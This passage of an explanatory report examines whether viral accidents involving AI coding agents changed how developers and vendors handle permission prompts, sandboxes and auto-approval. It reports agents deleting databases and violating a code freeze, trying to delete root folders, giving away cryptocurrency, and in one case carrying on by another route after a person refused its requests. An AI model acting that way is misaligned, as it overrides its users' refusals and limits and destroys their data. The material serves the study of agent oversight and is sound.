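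This interviewee's precautions can't be credited to the stories alone. The interviewee had also seen an agent ask to delete the computer's C drive, where Windows normally keeps its system files. Another time, after the interviewee refused several requests, an agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee found reading every request exhausting, and kept backups and used Git so that mistakes would be recoverable.

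Another interviewee, by contrast, was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". This person also paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox. If they used one consistently, they might have been safer than someone who read every permission request on an unprotected computer.

The survey suggests that their experience is common.

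| What practitioners said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

Salerno and colleagues think the share of developers who had become less careful is probably an underestimate, because the developers were judging themselves. Fatigue and deadlines were two of the reasons they became less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Any caution that a horror story prompts has to withstand these pressures every day, long after the developer has read it.

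Trust also changed how people behaved. About 57% said they were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 32% of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Relying on an agent's record is reasonable up to a point, but the OpenClaw routine that emptied Yue's inbox had worked for weeks on a smaller inbox. People could also trust an agent without believing everything it reported. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

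Isolation had wider appeal, since 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. This is reassuring only if the environment keeps the agent away from anything valuable. People may relax inside a sandbox even when, like the default one in the bicycle shop, it leaves the important files within reach.

People also seem to overestimate how well they will supervise an agent. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 113 people oversaw a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent was working. Their rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. People explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

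### The people who build agents

Vendors made many of the repairs after viral accidents, so it also matters how developers of agent products choose which risks to fix. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build such products for uses including customer support and IT. These developers are more like the engineers at Replit or Railway than like the bicycle-shop developer.

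Each developer first chose the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and reliability. They then rated how relevant various related risks were to their product. The researchers drew five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order.

Developers mostly gave product and business reasons. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 mentioned whether users would adopt it, and 12 mentioned failures in live use. Legal compliance came up 11 times and business objectives nine times. Developers paid less attention to broader harms such as job losses, partly because the method let them rank a societal risk only if they had already picked a related principle and called the risk relevant. Fourteen developers worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information, but this concern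 is hard to classify because a leak of customer data also hurts the business.

Developers with these priorities would take a deleted customer database seriously, because it is plainly a product failure. One developer's IT agent had alarmed the company's security team by "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a system. But knowing about a risk did not guarantee that developers would fix it. Twenty-two developers described the engineering work that safeguards require, and 15 described risks in components that other teams had built or that they considered someone else's job. Twelve pointed out that safeguards can make an agent less useful, and one of them said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

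Several developers prioritized risks that worried clients or threatened users' trust. A viral story could turn a neglected fault into such a risk, as Crane's post may have done for Railway, but the interviews don't show that this happened at IBM.

In the surveys and interviews, people who build agents disagreed about blame. One called the agent "just a tool" and said that if it worked badly, the office worker using it was to blame. Another said that nobody would want to fire an employee for something the agent did. A team that blames the user might read a joke about a careless user as confirmation that the product is fine.

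Even teams willing to use safeguards lacked dependable ones. Seventeen developers worried that the available controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. Eight raised the risk that agents would break the written policies meant to govern them, as Replit's agent did when it violated Lemkin's code freeze. One developer called their team's disclaimer about possible mistakes "a crappy solution".

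### Comparing the three samples

| Study | Participants | How they joined | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 203 users of coding agents, mostly in the United States | Social media, referrals and Prolific; paid | People who rush through surveys, and perhaps through prompts |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents; over half of the latter worked in Sweden or Brazil | Professional contacts, Reddit and social media; unpaid | People who had never noticed a permission request |
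| Lee and colleagues | 35 builders of agent products | Recruitment within IBM; paid | Teams that had done nothing about agent risks |

None of the three studies used a random sample, so the percentages describe the people who answered, not developers in general. All three samples probably lean towards people interested in the subject. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already tried to address risks, and even these developers described many reasons for putting off safety work.

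In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, eight of the 115 respondents said they had not noticed agents asking for permission, so they skipped the questions about it. This group could easily include people who had used automatic approval from the start, in which case the results for those questions would leave out some of the least cautious users.

Nearly half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read requests carefully, while 64% in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved something without close review. These findings are compatible, because the same person can read deletion requests closely and approve web searches with little review. Wu and colleagues also asked about seven types of action separately, which gave people seven chances to report a lapse.

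Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited what their agents did, but 58% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions wanted a lasting record of it. This suggests that the lack of logs is partly due to the tools, as well as to indifference. If vendors kept a readable log by default, it might help people who would never set one up, whatever stories of agent mishaps they had heard.

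### What developers can report about themselves

People can't reliably report their own inattention, because they remember little about a prompt they approved without thinking. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking about the past month and keeping the survey anonymous. Even so, developers can be wrong about things that seem easier to notice. The researchers cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when they actually took 19% longer.

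Few people have a reason to falsely admit to approving commands without reading them, so the 64% who reported doing so is probably an underestimate. The 48% who said they read requests carefully may include some who intend to but don't.

People can honestly misreport their safeguards. Of the 53% who say they restrict an agent's access, some may have set a limit that code enforces, while others may have written "do not touch the live database" in a file of instructions. Yan's reconstructed episodes show that users often treat the two as the same. Crane, for example, would probably have said that his access token was limited to managing web addresses.

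Researchers can learn more about why developers act as they do from surveys and interviews than from logs of approved commands. A log would not show that one developer approved a command because a deadline was three hours away, or that another became careful after reading horror stories. But developers can't reliably remember what a particular story changed. A developer who installed a sandbox in March may sincerely credit an accident she read about in April. To study the effect of a joke, researchers would need to record developers' settings before they see it and again some weeks later.

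## Records of how sandboxes and permission controls spread

Vendors date their announcements, and their products log what users approve, so these records don't rely on developers to remember correctly what changed their habits. They also cover far more people than any survey does. But they don't show what anyone had read beforehand, so they are better evidence of when safeguards spread than of why.

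### What vendors added

Anthropic's post *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced an optional sandbox for Claude Code. Anthropic explained that constantly clicking "approve" slows developers down and leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It also wanted to contain prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Inside the company, the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84%. The post did not mention Lemkin's database, which Replit's agent had deleted three months earlier. A second version of the post, also dated 2025, adds unintended file deletion to the list of risks.

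Other vendors gave similar reasons. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) describes how Cursor introduced its sandbox over three months. GitHub (2026) added an experimental sandbox for its coding assistant, Copilot, in the editor VS Code. Docker (2026), which makes software for running programs in isolation, launched a sandbox for coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains a Codex feature in which a separate AI agent decides whether an action may go beyond the sandbox.

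| Date | Vendor | What it added | Reason it gave | Earlier viral accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Optional sandbox in Claude Code | Approval fatigue, slow work, prompt injection | Replit, three months before |
| Late 2025 to February 2026 | Cursor | Sandbox, introduced in stages | Approval fatigue; mistakes such as deleted databases | Replit, several months before |
| 4 February 2026 | GitHub | Experimental sandbox for Copilot's commands; rules for automatic approval | Confidence, safety and control | Replit, over six months before |
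| 6 March 2026 | GitHub | Checks that can block a command before it runs; branching a conversation from a saved point | Longer and more complex tasks | Yue's inbox, about two weeks before |
| 31 March 2026 | Docker | Sandbox for coding agents | Letting agents run without asking, despite the risk of destructive commands | Grigorev's database, weeks before |
| 8 April 2026 | GitHub | A choice of permission level for each session | Control over which actions need a person | Grigorev's database, weeks before |
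| Late April 2026 | OpenAI | Automated review of actions outside Codex's sandbox | Approval fatigue, frustration, users switching off all limits | PocketOS, the same week |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic | Optional auto mode in Claude Code | Approval fatigue; accidents inside the company | Date too vague to compare |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Check for unsaved work before some destructive commands | Making auto mode safer | PocketOS, up to three months before |
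| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic | Auto mode as the default on individual and team plans | Habitual approval; longer uninterrupted work | PocketOS, nearly four months before |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists checkpoints, Claude Code's built-in undo points, so the feature existed by August 2026.

Some of these releases both tightened and loosened control. Alongside its permission levels, GitHub introduced Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete. A month earlier, it had let users turn on automatic approval for everything by typing "/yolo", and advised them to use it with the sandbox.

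"YOLO" is a joke about recklessness, and Docker also used it, promising to let people run agents "in YOLO Mode, Safely". Vendors supply the comic framing here, when a developer is choosing a setting. Anthropic's equivalent option has "dangerously" in its name, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions still start with permission prompts bypassed, so a frightening name evidently doesn't stop people. No known study has tested whether a funny name leads more people to use such a setting.

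### Did safeguards follow the viral accidents?

None of the vendors in the table named a viral accident as its reason for adding sandboxes or permission controls. Cursor warned in general terms that a mistaken agent can delete databases. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it cited real accidents from its internal log, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project.

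Replit and Railway, by contrast, tied their repairs to accidents on their own platforms. The difference makes sense because Railway had to tell angry customers how it would prevent another such deletion, while Anthropic didn't need to cite a competitor's accident to explain its sandbox.

The reasons companies give in these announcements are also incomplete evidence, because the announcements are partly advertising. Promising fewer interruptions sells a product better than describing how someone lost everything. An executive could have funded a sandbox because of a viral story that the announcement doesn't mention, and only internal records would show this.

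Release dates don't show whether accidents prompted new safeguards, because accidents were so frequent that almost any safeguard would have come soon after one. Zhong and colleagues counted 158 public reports of confirmed harm between February 2024 and March 2026, or about one every five days. If such accidents happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the two weeks before any given release would be 1 − e^(−14/5), or about 94%. Viral accidents are rarer, but people can choose after the fact which ones to count as viral.

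The products were also changing constantly. GitHub moved VS Code to weekly releases in early 2026, so a new version would follow any later accident within days.

OpenAI released Codex's automated review in the same week that an agent deleted the PocketOS database. Trębacz and colleagues had tested the feature on records of OpenAI's own Codex use from March, so the work was well under way before the accident. The order of events in the table can therefore mislead readers into taking the release for a quick response. Anthropic had also spent several months testing auto mode before making it the default.

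From late July 2026, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had entered real outside systems. These serious security failures, with their possible legal consequences, gave vendors another reason to tighten their controls. If a vendor did so that autumn, it would be hard to attribute the change to the jokes about Craig's 48,000 files.

A close match between an accident and a fix is better evidence that the accident led to the fix than the order of events is. Railway's 48-hour delay addressed the exact command that had deleted Crane's data. The general sandboxes in the table don't match any particular accident as closely.

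### What companies told their staff

Employers can also restrict agents without waiting for vendors or individual developers to act. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, reports that executives at Meta and other companies banned employees from using OpenClaw on work machines. He attributes the bans to the number of tech workers who had embraced OpenClaw. He also calls giving such an agent access to files and a web browser an obvious security risk. He doesn't quote the executives' reasons.

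The bans are poor evidence that Yue's story changed company policy. Landymore, writing within days of her post, described them as already in place. Her own employer had apparently judged OpenClaw too risky for work computers independently of her joke. Other stories were circulating, though, including one from an OpenAI researcher who said he had lost $450,000 when his OpenClaw agent gave its cryptocurrency to a stranger who begged for it.

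In March 2026, Nolan reported that Amazon had held a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages affected its website and app. According to CNBC and the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that this reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon described the meeting as a regular weekly one. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a system that had let a user's error spread too far.

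The wording affects which repair looks sensible. A team that blames AI-assisted changes may require more review of them. If it instead blames the system for letting errors spread, it may limit the damage any engineer can do, which could also protect against agents even if nobody mentions them.

Other companies have changed what their engineers' agents can do by default. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside a sandbox, where an agent needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar site. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were making engineers more likely to skip all checks. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees, so that safety no longer depended on each team's hand-written list of permitted commands. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are weak evidence of how common such policies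 are, but it doesn't cite a viral story as a reason for either company's decision.

### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of logged behaviour. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

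| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, someone who turns on automatic approval may still be paying attention.

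The figures may be weaker evidence about the effect of experience than they seem. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Users this active may have used automatic approval from the start, so the comparison may partly reflect who kept using the product heavily rather than how users changed.

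Interruptions also have little to do with preventing accidents. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping an agent is useful only if the user notices in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate in independent logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. These developers therefore paid attention to results, though people who publish their sessions may be unusually attentive. Complaining about broken code is also easier than spotting a dangerous command before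 it runs.

Vendors have published few figures on how many people use a sandbox. Betts and colleagues report that a third of Cursor requests ran in a sandbox on operating systems that supported it. Sandboxed agents stopped to ask 40% less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's staff, 9,280 stayed inside Codex's sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. If people had reviewed all 720, the agent would have interrupted them 240 times as often.

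More is known about how people avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found overly broad rules among OpenAI's own staff too. Even people who study agent safety can find unsafe settings funny. While building a safeguard, these researchers joked in a footnote about their "favorite discovery", a settings file that permanently approved Codex's unrestricted mode.

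Nobody has published a comparison of these settings before and after a viral story. Vendors could make one from data they already have by checking whether more people than usual turned on the sandbox or removed a broad approval rule in the week after Yue's post. A similar change among users in a country where the story hardly spread would suggest another cause.

### The fiftieth prompt

Habituation means responding less to something that happens repeatedly without consequences. It affects permission prompts because most requests are harmless and they all look much alike. Researchers had already found that people notice web browser warnings less after repeated exposure.

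In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the paid testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length. Habituation may not explain the testers' entire drop. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless Anthropic placed the dangerous command at random, the later group could contain more people who were careless from the start.

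High approval rates are weaker evidence of carelessness. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it later gave a figure of 97%. But if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To judge from an approval rate whether users are careless, we would also need to know how many requests they should have refused.

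People do reject an agent's proposals when they can judge them. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points to a likely reason for part of the gap: most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a list of changed files would.

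In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in code review. They examined 11,429 reviews of coding agents' submissions on GitHub, made over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the agent's code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
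| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Typical time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

They also divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Between the first group and the last, written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

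Yu and colleagues offer several arguments against the alternative explanation that the agents got better. The size of the submissions stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't just receiving easier work. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas improving agents should have made the date matter more. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

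These arguments support habituation, but they don't rule out the possibility that the agents improved. Reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so it is hard to separate the effect of their experience from that of better agents. Reviewers might also become more lenient only towards agents because only the agents improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. The planted command is stronger evidence of habituation than the code reviews because it had a known right answer.

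Habituation is another reason to prefer jokes that lead readers to restrict an agent's access over jokes that make them resolve to check every prompt. Salerno and colleagues similarly conclude that designers shouldn't build software that treats repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants, because the user may only be tired.

### Safeguards that nobody chose

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Suppose 10% of developers change their sandbox setting, whichever way it starts. Then 10% will use the sandbox if it's off by default, and 90% will if it's on. The developers in both cases could have the same opinions about agents and have read the same jokes.

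Defaults for similar products differed considerably in early 2026. Zhong and colleagues compared six.

| Product | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|
| Codex's command-line version, Cursor | On, but the agent could ask to run a failed command outside it |
| Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot in VS Code | Off until the user turned it on |
| OpenCode | None |

A developer who used Codex was therefore more likely to have a sandbox than one who used Gemini CLI, even if the second developer worried more about accidents. OpenAI also presents the sandbox as a solution to approval fatigue, so users may want the sandbox even if they aren't afraid of the agent.

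*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code was read-only by default and needed explicit approval to edit files or run commands. That default relied on people reading the approval prompts. On 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans began opening in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

The bicycle-shop developer might not have heard of auto mode or any deleted database when she opened her laptop that morning. If she had never changed the setting, an automated reviewer would now check her agent's riskier actions by default. She would be counted in a sharp August rise on a graph of safeguard use, but what developers had been laughing about in July would not explain her part in it.

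The change may have made her safer without making her more careful. In May and June, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a fair test of the two modes, since users had chosen between them, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a developer who assumes the new default prevents all harm could skip that review.

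Old permissions can also persist by default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, found that new sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, didn't inherit earlier permissions, but reopened sessions kept the ones the user had already granted. The permissions in a reopened session may therefore reflect a user's earlier opinion, even if she has since become much more cautious, perhaps after reading about someone's lost inbox.

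Settings that people have to change themselves, such as an optional sandbox or an independent backup, are therefore the best place to look for an effect of jokes on users. Even there, use could rise for other reasons, such as a new instruction from an employer. Jokes could also influence the few people who choose defaults. If a post about Biscuit persuaded one engineer at a vendor to turn the sandbox on for everyone, the change could protect thousands of developers who never saw the post, and nothing in their usage logs would connect them to the joke.
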